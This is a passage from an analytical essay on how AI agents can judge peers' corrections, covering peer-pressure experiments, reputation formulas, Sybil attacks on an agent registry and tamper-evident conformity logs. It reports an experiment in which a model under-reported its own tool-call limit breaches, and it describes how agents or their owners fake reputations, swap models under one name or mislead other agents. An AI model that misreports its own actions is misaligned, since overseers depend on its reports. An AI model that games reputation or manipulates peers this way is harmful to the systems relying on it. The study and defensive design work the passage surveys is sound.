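The step-by-step and reflection prompts each reduced harmful and beneficial revisions by similar proportions. With step-by-step thinking, the model could still see the reasoning for its first answer when it answered again, which may have made it less likely to change that answer. When all six peers were right, the share of models' wrong answers that stayed unchanged rose from 27.4% to 50.3%. Reflection mostly returned models to their first answers. It reversed 48% of harmful revisions and 30% of beneficial ones, so it was somewhat selective but still undid many good corrections. Neither prompt gave the model new information about the question, so the limits of its self-knowledge still applied.

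Greater stubbornness can still be worthwhile if peers are often wrong, as they might be when many are hostile strangers. Suppose a receiver starts out right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and its mistakes are unrelated to its peers'. If the table's rates carried over, thinking step by step would save more right answers than it lost once unanimous peers were wrong more than about 16% of the time.

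Gong and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the loss of right answers on HotpotQA in any of four models. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first or having it answer before it saw the draft didn't help either. Reasoning worked much better against conflicts that the researchers had inserted themselves, cutting the share of right answers lost from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 15% to 1% for Kimi. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well a defence works against a peer's ordinary mistakes.

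Receivers recovered the most answers when the researchers told them where the draft's error was. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. But someone must already have found the error to give its location.

Removing all peer messages also removes the many that are right. When receivers had their own evidence, showing them the drafts lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, because the help and harm nearly cancelled out. A filter that removes suspect drafts is useful only if enough of the drafts it flags are wrong. Gong and colleagues estimated that this share must exceed about 66% for database queries, where 61% of drafts were wrong, and 94% for a question set where only 13% were. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the filter, its flags were right 92% of the time on the database queries, which was accurate enough, but only 35% of the time on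 the question set, which was far too low.

A wrong conclusion can also come with useful reasoning. On one question set, wrong drafts from Kimi K2.6 lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't. The gain apparently came from useful facts Kimi had found before reaching the wrong conclusion. Likewise, if a stranger mentions a maintainer's notice and recommends a replacement, the coding agent could follow up the notice without installing the replacement.

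### How a track record changes checking

The peers in these experiments had no track record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied what happens as agents build a track record, measuring trust by how much an agent pays to check its teammates.

In Chen's game, four agents must combine the answers to four arithmetic puzzles into a password. Each agent knows one answer. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. An agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see another puzzle and solve it. It can also try a password or pass. A wrong password kills the agent that tries it, and if nobody tries one in a round, one agent dies at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes, so skipping a check saves a coin but risks a fatal mistake.

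The model under test controls three agents, and a script controls the fourth. Some models check more than others regardless of their partners, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that carries no memory from one game to the next. Every partner is a stranger to this no-history baseline. The table gives checks per game, only for games in which the scripted partner was right.

| Model | No history | Partner always right | Partner wrong only in the first game |
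|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a consistently reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by about 41%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

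These figures cover checks on the whole team. GPT-5.1's no-history version directed only about 7% of its checks at the scripted partner, so its later drop in checking came mostly from checking its other teammates less. It may have learned that the team was reliable, not that this partner was.

The models responded differently to an error in the first game. Over the next ten games, GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more than they did with a perfect partner but less than they did with no history. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as often as it did with no history, while Sonnet checked as often as it did with a perfect partner. GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had made the error, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet continued to spread their checks across the team.

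Chen then varied the timing of two failures. When both came at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 24% when they came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks barely changed, so the timing affected whom the models checked more than how much they checked.

Chen suggests that two failures in a row are easier to summarise as a pattern. But part of the difference could arise because the averages for spread-out failures include games two to four, before the second failure, while the averages for early adjacent failures come entirely from later games.

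In another schedule, the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's to 2.87, both above their rates with a perfect partner. By the last three games, Opus directed a smaller share of its checks at this partner than at one that had failed twice at the start (39% against 55%), while GPT-5.1 did the opposite (92% against 82%). A partner's early success may lead one model to scrutinize it less after later failures and another to scrutinize it more. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, so these smaller comparisons are tentative.

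GPT-5.1 won the most coins under every schedule. Gemini 2.5 Flash won the fewest, and 99% of its agents' deaths came in rounds where nobody tried a password. But the game penalises delay heavily, while the coding agent may lose very little by spending another minute on a registry page. GPT-5.1's success is therefore a poor reason for the coding agent to check less.

### Teaching a model to use the record

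A model can be given a peer's track record and make little use of it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first gave small models a question, two peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer had answered all five correctly and the other had answered all five incorrectly. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

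They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the peers' track records should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had learned to judge the current answers and largely ignored the peers' history. It still depended heavily on its peers, and its accuracy fell to 48.7% when both were wrong.

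Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task in two. In the first stage, the model receives only the record and writes a profile of each peer's reliability, so the peers' answers to the new question can't influence the profiles. In the second, it receives the profiles, the new question and those answers, but not the record. Training adds a separate reward for naming the most reliable peer.

The separation seems to matter. Adding the same reward to the one-stage version lowered accuracy on mathematics with bare answers from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess which peer was reliable from clues in the new answers.

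The main test used four peers. In the deceptive version, one peer was always right and three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. In the honest version, four models of different strength all tried to answer correctly. The table compares accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, when peers showed their reasoning. Only Qwen 3-4B received the extra training; the larger models followed the two-stage procedure without it.

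| Model | Deceptive peers, no record | Deceptive peers, with record | Honest peers, no record | Honest peers, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 98.9% | 85.6% | 86.7% |

The record helped most when the majority was trying to deceive the model. The gains are rough estimates because the test had only 90 questions. On a second test of 40 harder science questions, when deceptive peers gave bare answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% with the record and 90% without it, a difference of only four questions.

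Relying on the record makes the model vulnerable when a peer's reliability changes. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that a once-reliable peer may later fail or be taken over by an attacker. Their tests also always included a strong peer for the model to find, and the model had a record for every peer. A true stranger has no earlier answers to base a profile on. The method could still help the coding agent if a peer it knows well comments on the stranger's warning.

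### Corrections that nobody answers

In controlled experiments, models often give in too easily. But on Moltbook, a public forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, agents rarely responded to corrections. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied about three weeks of activity there in January and February 2026. They matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on similar topics, using older Reddit comments to limit text written by language models.

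Researchers looked for replies that challenged an earlier comment with phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". The challenged author returned to the exchange in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook, compared with 40.9% on Reddit.

The phrase search was less accurate on Moltbook than on Reddit. GPT-5.4 classified 66% of a sample of flagged Reddit comments as real challenges, but only 22% of a Moltbook sample. If authors had returned only after real challenges, the corrected rates would be about 5% on Moltbook and 62% on Reddit. The gap would still be large, but the ratio would be about 11 to 1 rather than 34 to 1.

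Moltbook authors rarely returned after any kind of reply, critical or not. Only 6.4% of Moltbook comments replied to another comment rather than to the original post, compared with 66.3% on Reddit. In a stricter sample of 100 challenges, the author returned in eight cases, and two language-model judges agreed that four of those exchanges contained a substantive attempt to resolve the issue, such as a clarification or a partial concession.

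Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four models to see whether the models or the forum's design was responsible. They varied whether the model could see the text of the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether it could take more than one turn. Seeing the text had a large effect on all four. GPT-5.4 used phrases associated with repair, such as "fair point" or "to clarify", in 40.9% of cases when it saw the challenge, compared with 7.8% when it saw no text and 7.3% when it saw an unrelated comment of the same length on the same topic. Reddit's return rate is also 40.9%, but it measures something different and the match is a coincidence.

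In the controlled experiments, the researchers put the peer's message in the model's input and asked for another answer. On a forum, other software has to restart the agent, find the reply and show it to the model. If any of these steps fails, the model never sees the correction. When the text was hidden and there was no notification, GPT-5.4 produced repair phrases in 2 to 3% of cases. That is still above the rate on Moltbook, where the same kind of phrase search found no direct repairs, so the forum's design may not fully explain their absence.

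The two kinds of study also count different behavior. An agent yields by changing its answer, but it can return to a discussion to concede, explain or defend its original claim. Zhang and colleagues count new evidence for a disputed claim as a possible repair. They also had no answer key for Moltbook, so some of the ignored challenges may have had no merit. The low return rate therefore doesn't show that agents on the forum were stubborn.

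The coding agent's problem depends partly on the software around it. If that software adds every incoming message to the model's input before its next step, the agent is in much the same position as the receivers in the controlled experiments and may give in too easily. If messages wait in a queue that the model never reads, even a true and well-supported warning has no effect. A missing reply doesn't show which of these happened, because an agent can read a stranger's message, say nothing and install the replacement anyway.

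## Referrals, reputation scores and group membership

The coding agent has no history with the stranger that called its package abandoned, but other agents may. To use their experience, it needs a way to estimate reliability from past outcomes and a way to discount estimates it receives second-hand.

### Turning outcomes into an estimate

Suppose an agent has seen *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones from another party, counting a warning that held up as a good outcome. A common estimate of the chance that the next outcome will be good is

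(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* (Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles) takes this formula from an earlier model, the Beta Reputation System. The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the evidence. With no evidence the curve is flat, because every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and its average is 0.5. The middle 95% of the flat curve runs from 0.025 to 0.975, which rules out almost nothing, so the 0.5 reflects a lack of evidence rather than a finding that the stranger is right half the time. For the corrector in the earlier example, with eighteen sound warnings out of twenty, the estimate is 19/22, or 0.86, and the middle 95% narrows to between 0.70 and 0.97.

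Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, point out that one good outcome in two and 100 in 200 both give a probability of 0.5, although the range is 0.09 to 0.91 in the first case and 0.43 to 0.57 in the second. They therefore record a certainty with each probability, defined as the area under the probability distribution's curve that lies above the flat curve for no evidence. Certainty is 0 with no evidence, 0.25 after one outcome, and 0.99 after 100 outcomes that all went the same way.

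An agent's record also depends on whom it dealt with, so the same honest corrector would earn a much better record among careless agents than among careful ones. In the earlier calculation, its objections were right 64% of the time when receivers were right 80% of the time, but only 27% of the time when receivers were right 95% of the time.

### Working through a referral

If the coding agent knows another agent that has dealt with the stranger, it can ask for a referral. Wang and colleagues use a formula that expresses an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the coding agent's belief in the referrer is 0.8, and the referrer reports 0.9 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty about the stranger. The coding agent multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by 0.8 and treats the rest as uncertainty:

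belief = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

disbelief = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

uncertainty = 1 − 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.24

Doubt about the referrer increases uncertainty about the stranger, but disbelief stays low because praise from an unreliable source is not evidence that the stranger is bad. Longer chains lose information quickly. If the opinion passes through three referrers, each with a belief of 0.8 in the next, belief in the stranger falls to 0.46 and uncertainty rises to 0.51.

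The 0.8 should measure how well the referrer judges others, which may differ from how well it does its own work. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) gives the example of someone who serves good food but gives poor recommendations of other people. Wang and colleagues update trust in a referrer by comparing its report with what the client later observes, and they give more weight to confident reports. If a provider turns out to be good, a referrer that reported 100 bad outcomes loses about four times as much trust as one that reported a single bad outcome.

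When several referrers report, the client discounts each report and adds up the evidence. If two reports each amount to nine good outcomes and one bad one after discounting, the total is eighteen good and two bad. Adding them is correct only if the referrers are independent. If both repeat what a third agent told them, the client has counted the same ten outcomes twice.

### Computing one score for a whole network

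Asking around is slow, so some systems compute a score that everyone can use. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes an algorithm meant to reduce downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. The algorithm gives each peer a single global trust value based on its history of uploads.

Each peer *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with peer *j* from its satisfactory ones and sets any negative result to zero. It then scales its results so that its ratings of all peers, written *c*ᵢⱼ, add up to 1. The system repeats the following update until the trust values *t* stop changing:

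new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* *p*ⱼ

The sum weights each rating by the trust placed in the peer that gave it. The last term reserves a fixed share *a* of all trust for peers that the designers trusted in advance, and *p*ⱼ is peer *j*'s portion of that share.

A small invented network shows why the last term matters. The designers trust P in advance, and P gives all its trust to A. A returns 90% of its trust to P and gives 10% to X, which once fooled A. X and Y belong to one operator and rate only each other. If *a* is 0, X and Y end up with all the trust in the network, because they receive some of A's trust in every round and return none. If *a* is 0.1, they end up with about 30%, and if it is 0.2, with about 15%. Adding a hundred more fake peers behind X would not increase the group's total, because that depends on how much trust enters through A.

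That protection depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well. Liu and colleagues object that attackers will target these peers and that nothing guarantees the peers will stay trustworthy. A single global score also ignores subject matter, so a peer could earn a high score by uploading sound files and then use it to support claims about package maintenance.

### References and resemblance

FIRE, the model that Huynh and colleagues designed for open systems, combines four sources of evidence. Huynh's thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, describes where each comes from and adds a measure of how credible the reporters are. The examples in the right-hand column apply the four sources to the coding agent.

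| Source in FIRE | Where it comes from | What it could mean for a stranger's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | Direct experience | Nothing, since the two have never dealt with each other |
| Role-based trust | The relationship between the parties' roles | Both agents work for the same company |
| Witness reputation | Reports from other agents | The coding agent asks others about the stranger |
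| Certified reputation | References from third parties | The stranger presents ratings from earlier partners |

When a stranger carries its own references, the coding agent doesn't have to find witnesses, but the references are selective, as Huynh and colleagues warned. Suppose a stranger has twelve good ratings and eight bad ones. The full record gives an estimate of 13/22, or 0.59, but if the stranger shows only ten of the good ratings, the estimate rises to 11/12, or 0.92. Signatures could prove that the references shown are genuine, but they wouldn't reveal how many the stranger left out.

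Without any reports, an agent can still judge a stranger by how similar agents have behaved. Liu and colleagues' StereoTrust model does this using the agent's own past dealings. The agent groups its former partners by features such as occupation or location, estimates each group's reliability from the outcomes of dealings with its members, and combines the estimates for the groups the stranger seems to fit. In one of their examples, a reader finds an unrated review of a jazz album by an unknown contributor. The reader might expect a better review if the contributor usually reviews hi-fi equipment than if they usually review handheld games.

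Suppose the coding agent has received 40 warnings from agents run by security firms, of which 34 were right, and 60 from anonymous agents, of which 15 were right. Knowing nothing else about the sender, it would estimate that a new warning has an 83% chance of being right if it comes from a security firm's agent and a 26% chance if it comes from an anonymous one. On data from the review site Epinions, Liu and colleagues found that StereoTrust compared favourably with models that used more complete histories. When some history of the stranger is available, they also divide each group into honest and dishonest members, which made the estimates more accurate.

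Group estimates can be unfair to individuals. An anonymous agent that is always right still starts at 26%, and if the coding agent ignores all anonymous warnings, it will never collect the evidence that could change that estimate. Occasionally checking a warning from a low-rated group would help provide that evidence.

Imitation is probably the more serious problem among software agents. Liu and colleagues assume that third parties maintain most profiles, which makes them hard to forge, and they expect the model to learn that easily forged features are uninformative. The coding agent would have to be fooled several times before it learned that. Some genuine features may also be uninformative. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most AI agents relied on three model families. Two agents can therefore share a model and still behave differently because their owners gave them different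 prompts and tools.

### When most reporters may be lying

Parhizkar and colleagues note that some reputation systems assume most reporters are honest and treat reports that differ from the majority as unreliable. Suppose 100 agents report on a stranger whose warnings are right 20% of the time. Forty honest agents report 0.2, and sixty of the stranger's accomplices report 0.9. The plain average is 0.62. A filter that discards minority reports removes the honest ones and raises the estimate to 0.9.

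Their own method doesn't need an honest majority. It starts by weighting all reporters equally. After each dealing with the stranger, it multiplies each reporter's weight by exp(−*η* × loss), where the loss is the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 for good, 0 for bad) and *η* sets how fast the weights change. With *η* = 0.6, five bad outcomes in a row reduce an accomplice's weight to about a tenth of an honest reporter's, and the estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.29. In simulations with ten parties and 100 reporters, the method did about as well on average as the best of the more complicated systems they tested. The reporters' lies included disparaging good parties and praising bad ones.

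However, the method keeps separate weights for each party being judged, because a reporter may be honest about some and lie about others. It therefore weights all reports about a new stranger equally, and the coding agent's estimate on first contact would be 0.62. The method learns who is lying only by acting on the reports and observing the results, which is of little use if the first bad package reaches a live system. The model in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) learns how much to rely on each witness and on first-hand evidence. Yu reports that it resists collusion, but it too learns from what it observes over time.

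### Extra names and discarded names

One operator could be running all sixty accomplices, which is called a Sybil attack. Hu and colleagues cite John Douceur's 2002 result that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority limits who can obtain an identity.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful reputation function can be both symmetric and Sybil-proof. A symmetric function judges agents only by the pattern of ratings between them and gives none of them a special starting position. An attacker can therefore use fake identities to copy the whole honest network, including its ratings. The fake copy of the most respected agent has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the function must give both the same score. EigenTrust avoids this by treating its pre-trusted peers differently from everyone else.

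Operators can also escape a bad score by registering an agent under a new name. An agent with two good outcomes and six bad ones has a score of 0.3, but the formula gives a new agent 0.5, so any agent scoring below 0.5 would gain by starting over. Parhizkar and colleagues give a new reporter the average weight of the existing ones, so any reporter with a below-average weight has the same incentive.

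A receiver that understands this has reason to treat a new name as a bad sign. According to Hu and colleagues, Friedman and Resnick showed in 2001 that when anyone can enter freely, no stable arrangement does better than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, and the coding agent loses the benefit of any true warnings they send while it distrusts them.

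### What happened in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. It was designed to help agents assess counterparts they don't know. One registry lists agents' identities, and another stores feedback about them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains, from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May.

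To look for Sybil attacks, they found the account that first sent money to each reviewer's account, traced the money back from there, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. The table shows how many reviewers they flagged, how much of the feedback those reviewers wrote, and how many rated agents had no feedback left once that feedback was removed.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Feedback written by flagged reviewers | Rated agents left without feedback |
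|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% of 618 | 41.4% | 15.8% of 1,559 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% of 76 | 96.3% | 77.9% of 4,310 |
| Base | 90.6% of 3,073 | 92.6% | 86.8% of 28,592 |

On Ethereum, flagged reviewers were a large majority but wrote less than half of the feedback, so most rated agents there still had some after the suspect feedback was removed. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged accounts wrote nearly all the feedback. Removing the suspect feedback left most rated agents on the other two blockchains with no score, rather than a bad one, so a receiver would be back at an estimate of 0.5 with almost no certainty.

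Accounts funded from the same source may still have different operators. A company might fund accounts for many unrelated customers, and Xiong and colleagues found one account that registered 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. They excluded funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but this wouldn't remove every innocent case. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) describe the flagged groups more cautiously, as candidates for coordinated campaigns. The behaviour of the largest groups does support the suspicion, since they moved through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same labels.

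On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain, and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

A single rating can be enough to change an agent's score greatly, because the registry accepts almost any value and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, the median agent on each blockchain would need only one more perfect rating to reach 90. The values also mix marks out of 5, marks out of 100 and revenues in dollars.

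Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average instead, so that one extreme value cannot decide the score. A median fails once attackers supply about half of the ratings. If the flags are right, attackers supply well over 90% of the ratings on two of the three blockchains, so the registry would also need to limit how much each operator can contribute. The standard's specification warns against averaging everyone's feedback and tells users to choose which reviewers to count, but the coding agent would then have to know which reviewers to trust, which was its original problem.

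These figures come from a young market in which few participants had much to lose. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Among agents on Base whose payments could be attributed, the median agent had received about 70 cents. Feedback might improve once more real business depends on it, but the rewards for faking it would also grow.

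### Whether the name still refers to the same agent

Even honest feedback may no longer apply to an agent because, as *Dissociative Identity* argues, its owner can change it while keeping its name. Hu and colleagues base this objection on eight conditions that reputation needs. The party must persist, behave consistently, meet the same partners repeatedly, and have a past that it and others remember. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment, it must suffer when its reputation falls, and new identities must be hard to obtain. Humans roughly meet these conditions because each has one lasting body that feels the consequences. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do not, since owners can also reset their memories and copy them easily.

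This allows several kinds of fraud. An owner can build a good reputation with a careful model and then swap in a worse one under the same name. Someone can copy a respected agent, alter the copy, and have it trusted because it resembles the original. An agent can also build a record in hours by doing many trivial jobs, then exploit it in one valuable transaction. After 200 obvious warnings that all hold up, the Beta estimate is 201/202, or 99.5%, regardless of how little each warning was worth.

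Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is structurally unsuited to such agents. That seems right for punishment aimed at the agent itself, because a penalty won't deter a model that starts its next session with no memory of it. A penalty could still deter the owner, who may have a business to lose. Hu and colleagues accept that holding owners responsible works for today's services with identifiable operators, but argue that it will work less well as agents delegate to other agents or run without any owner.

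Their conclusion is less convincing when reputation is used as a prediction. If changes of model are sometimes harmless, an old record is still some evidence, and the receiver can give it less weight. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the corrector with eighteen sound warnings out of twenty has changed completely, and that a changed corrector should get the no-history estimate of 0.5. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.75. The 30% is hard to estimate because owners can make changes without telling anyone, and a fraudulent owner will time a change to do the receiver the most harm.

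One remedy some researchers discuss is to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact model, prompt, tools and memory, and to reset its reputation when any of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change must be to justify a reset. If every revised prompt triggers one, most agents will always be newcomers. They also favour monitoring whether agents keep to declared rules, which requires a different kind of record from a score.

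### Charging endorsers and newcomers

Reputation is easy to fake when agents can vouch for others without risking anything. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose RepuLink, a system that makes endorsers accountable. A newcomer's starting reputation depends on its endorsers' reputations and how strongly they endorse it. If the newcomer later receives bad feedback, its endorsers lose reputation, and so do the agents that endorsed them. If it receives good feedback, they all gain reputation in the same way.

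The penalty shrinks with distance from the offender. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that endorsed only the offender receives half of the offender's penalty signal, and an agent that endorsed only the first agent receives a quarter. The system scales each agent's endorsements to add up to about 1, so an agent that endorses four others equally passes less reputation to each and receives an eighth of the signal if one of them misbehaves. Wu and Konstantinidis report that the system performed better than five other trust models on four measures in tests on real-world datasets.

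For the coding agent, an endorsement would then mean that a known party had put something at risk on the stranger's behalf. The scheme still depends on honest feedback, because a rival could damage an endorser by filing false complaints about the agent it endorsed. An unknown newcomer starts with no reputation, however honest it is. RepuLink also keeps the records of agents that leave, so that they can't clear a bad record by leaving and returning, but this works only if the system can recognize a returning agent under a new name.

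AgentValve instead limits how much damage a misplaced endorsement can do. It represents trust as a network of links, each capped at the amount of money one agent will risk on another. A payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough free capacity. The payment reserves that capacity, good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two honest agents each have a link with a capacity of 10 to a malicious agent that controls four fake identities. The links among the fake identities have capacities of up to 1,000, but the honest agents can lose at most 20 in total, because every payment to the group has to cross one of their two links. The number of fake identities makes no difference, as in the small EigenTrust network. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

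A new seller gets its first link by paying a fee to one of several parties called TrustRoots, so each new name costs money. Attackers might instead pose as buyers and leave bad reviews to use up honest agents' capacity, but they must first build up capacity by paying honest sellers. The system also limits the length of payment routes. With a limit of four links, each unit of capacity that attackers use can destroy at most three units between honest agents.

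The design assumes that the TrustRoots are honest, so it has the same weakness as EigenTrust. Entry fees don't solve the identity problem either. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but an owner can still replace the model after paying the deposit.

Zhang and colleagues apply AgentValve to payments, not to corrections. A receiver could adapt the idea by limiting the total loss it will risk on strangers vouched for by the same party. With a limit of 10 and the losses assumed earlier, the coding agent could try replacements from two such strangers in throwaway copies of the project, where each mistake would mean a loss of 5. It could not install either replacement on the live system, where a mistake would mean a loss of 100.

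## Records of rule-keeping as a substitute for reputation

The coding agent can use a conformity record without relying on other parties' opinions, provided it can tell what evidence supports each entry. In the earlier example, the record is the log of 312 warnings, and the corrector kept its promise to attach the maintainer's own notice in 300 of them.

### What each entry must contain

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a standard record for marketplaces where agents bid for software jobs. Its seven fields are the agent, the task, the checking procedure, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an "integrity" field for later disputes, reversals or penalties. Strength has its own field because passing an automated scan is weaker evidence than passing a hostile expert review.

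An agent that has never met the corrector also needs to see the rule itself, the signatures, and evidence linking the record to whoever is sending the correction now.

| Part | In the corrector's log | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Attach the maintainer's notice to every warning", in the version then in force | The corrector can choose a rule afterwards that fits what it did |
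| Act | The full warning and the attached notice | Nobody can repeat the check |
| Check | Who compared the notice with the maintainer's page, how, and with what result | A careful inspection looks the same as a formality |
| Signatures | The corrector's, and ideally the recipient's | Anyone could have written or altered the entry |
| Time | When the warning went out and when the check took place | Old conduct can pass for recent conduct |
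| Link to the present speaker | Proof that today's message comes from the same key, and ideally the same model, prompt and tools | A stranger can present someone else's record |

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), a proposal for communication between different people's agents, adds two sensible conventions. Readers should judge a commitment by the norms in force when the party made it. The record should also separate revisions made with notice from breaches, so a corrector that openly withdraws a mistaken warning does not look the same as one that broke its promise.

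### Who wrote the log

The easiest log to produce is one that a party writes about itself, but signing it doesn't make it accurate. In an experiment in Liu's paper, Claude Opus 5 answered factual questions under an instruction to make at most three or eight tool calls, depending on the condition, and reported how many it had made. By its own count, it broke the limit in 40 of 1,902 trials (2.1%), but the transcripts showed 295 breaches (15.5%). Its count of calls differed from the transcript's in 579 trials and was lower every time. This is one model in one experiment, and it may have lost track of its calls, but anyone relying on its reports would have missed most of the breaches.

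A party can also rewrite its log later. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. The owner could still recompute the whole chain undetected unless someone else holds an earlier fingerprint. In Liu's design, two parties sign each other's latest fingerprint whenever they synchronise, so each can detect later changes to the other's history.

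A countersigned log also records the counterpart's agreement about what happened. Liu requires only one party's signature for routine information, such as software versions, but both signatures for a judgement that changes a commitment, such as whether someone has fulfilled an obligation. The counterpart records its own judgement before opening the sender's conclusion. If it neither signs nor objects within an agreed time, the matter goes to the two human owners, and the log keeps the claim as an unanswered proposal. Only judgements with both signatures count towards a reputation. The second signature gives no protection if it comes from the same operator as the first. Suspicious feedback on ERC-8004, the public agent registry, suggests that accomplices can cost very little.

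When anyone can recompute a log, the reader doesn't have to believe either signatory. If the corrector's log holds each warning and a copy of the notice signed by the maintainer, the coding agent can repeat all 312 comparisons itself. But this works only for rules that a program can test from saved material, such as a rule that each warning must have a notice attached. A program can't readily test whether the corrector read the notice with care.

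Any of these logs may be missing entries without showing it. If the corrector leaves out its twelve breaches, its log shows a perfect record of 300 acts, all genuine. Liu acknowledges this and leaves proofs of completeness as an open problem. Chishti and colleagues note that the operator of a signed log can selectively delete entries, and they propose storing fingerprints on a blockchain that no participant controls. This would expose a later deletion but not an act that was never logged. Numbering warnings consecutively could help. If the corrector's latest warning is number 313 and its log holds only 300 earlier ones, twelve are missing. But the corrector could still run a second sequence for other recipients.

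These protections also seem to be rare in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found few reports of logs protected against tampering.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the log is complete and the corrector kept its rule in all *n* acts. If its true breach rate is *q* and the acts are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is

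*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No breach in 300 acts therefore puts the breach rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a party with a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean run of 300 at most about one time in twenty. The Beta formula used for reputation gives an average breach rate of 1/302, or 0.33%, so the 1% bound is about three times as conservative.

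Lowering the upper bound on the breach rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 acts without a breach. A single breach in 300 acts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The corrector's actual log has twelve breaches in 312 acts, which gives an observed rate of 3.8% and an upper bound of about 6%.

The calculation requires past acts to be comparable with the next one, and an agent can choose its tasks so that they aren't. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation, even in a ledger nobody can alter, by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose 290 of the corrector's 300 warnings concerned packages with a notice on the front page, and the other ten required a search through old mailing lists. If the present warning also requires such a search, only those ten are relevant.

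The acts in a record also have to be independent. If one script sent a hundred warnings in a minute, it either attached a notice to all of them or to none, so the hundred count for little more than one. A change of model also shortens the useful record, so the identity objection to reputation applies here too. Liu's framework lets a new agent inherit the record of the role it fills, which could make a new model's record look much longer than it is.

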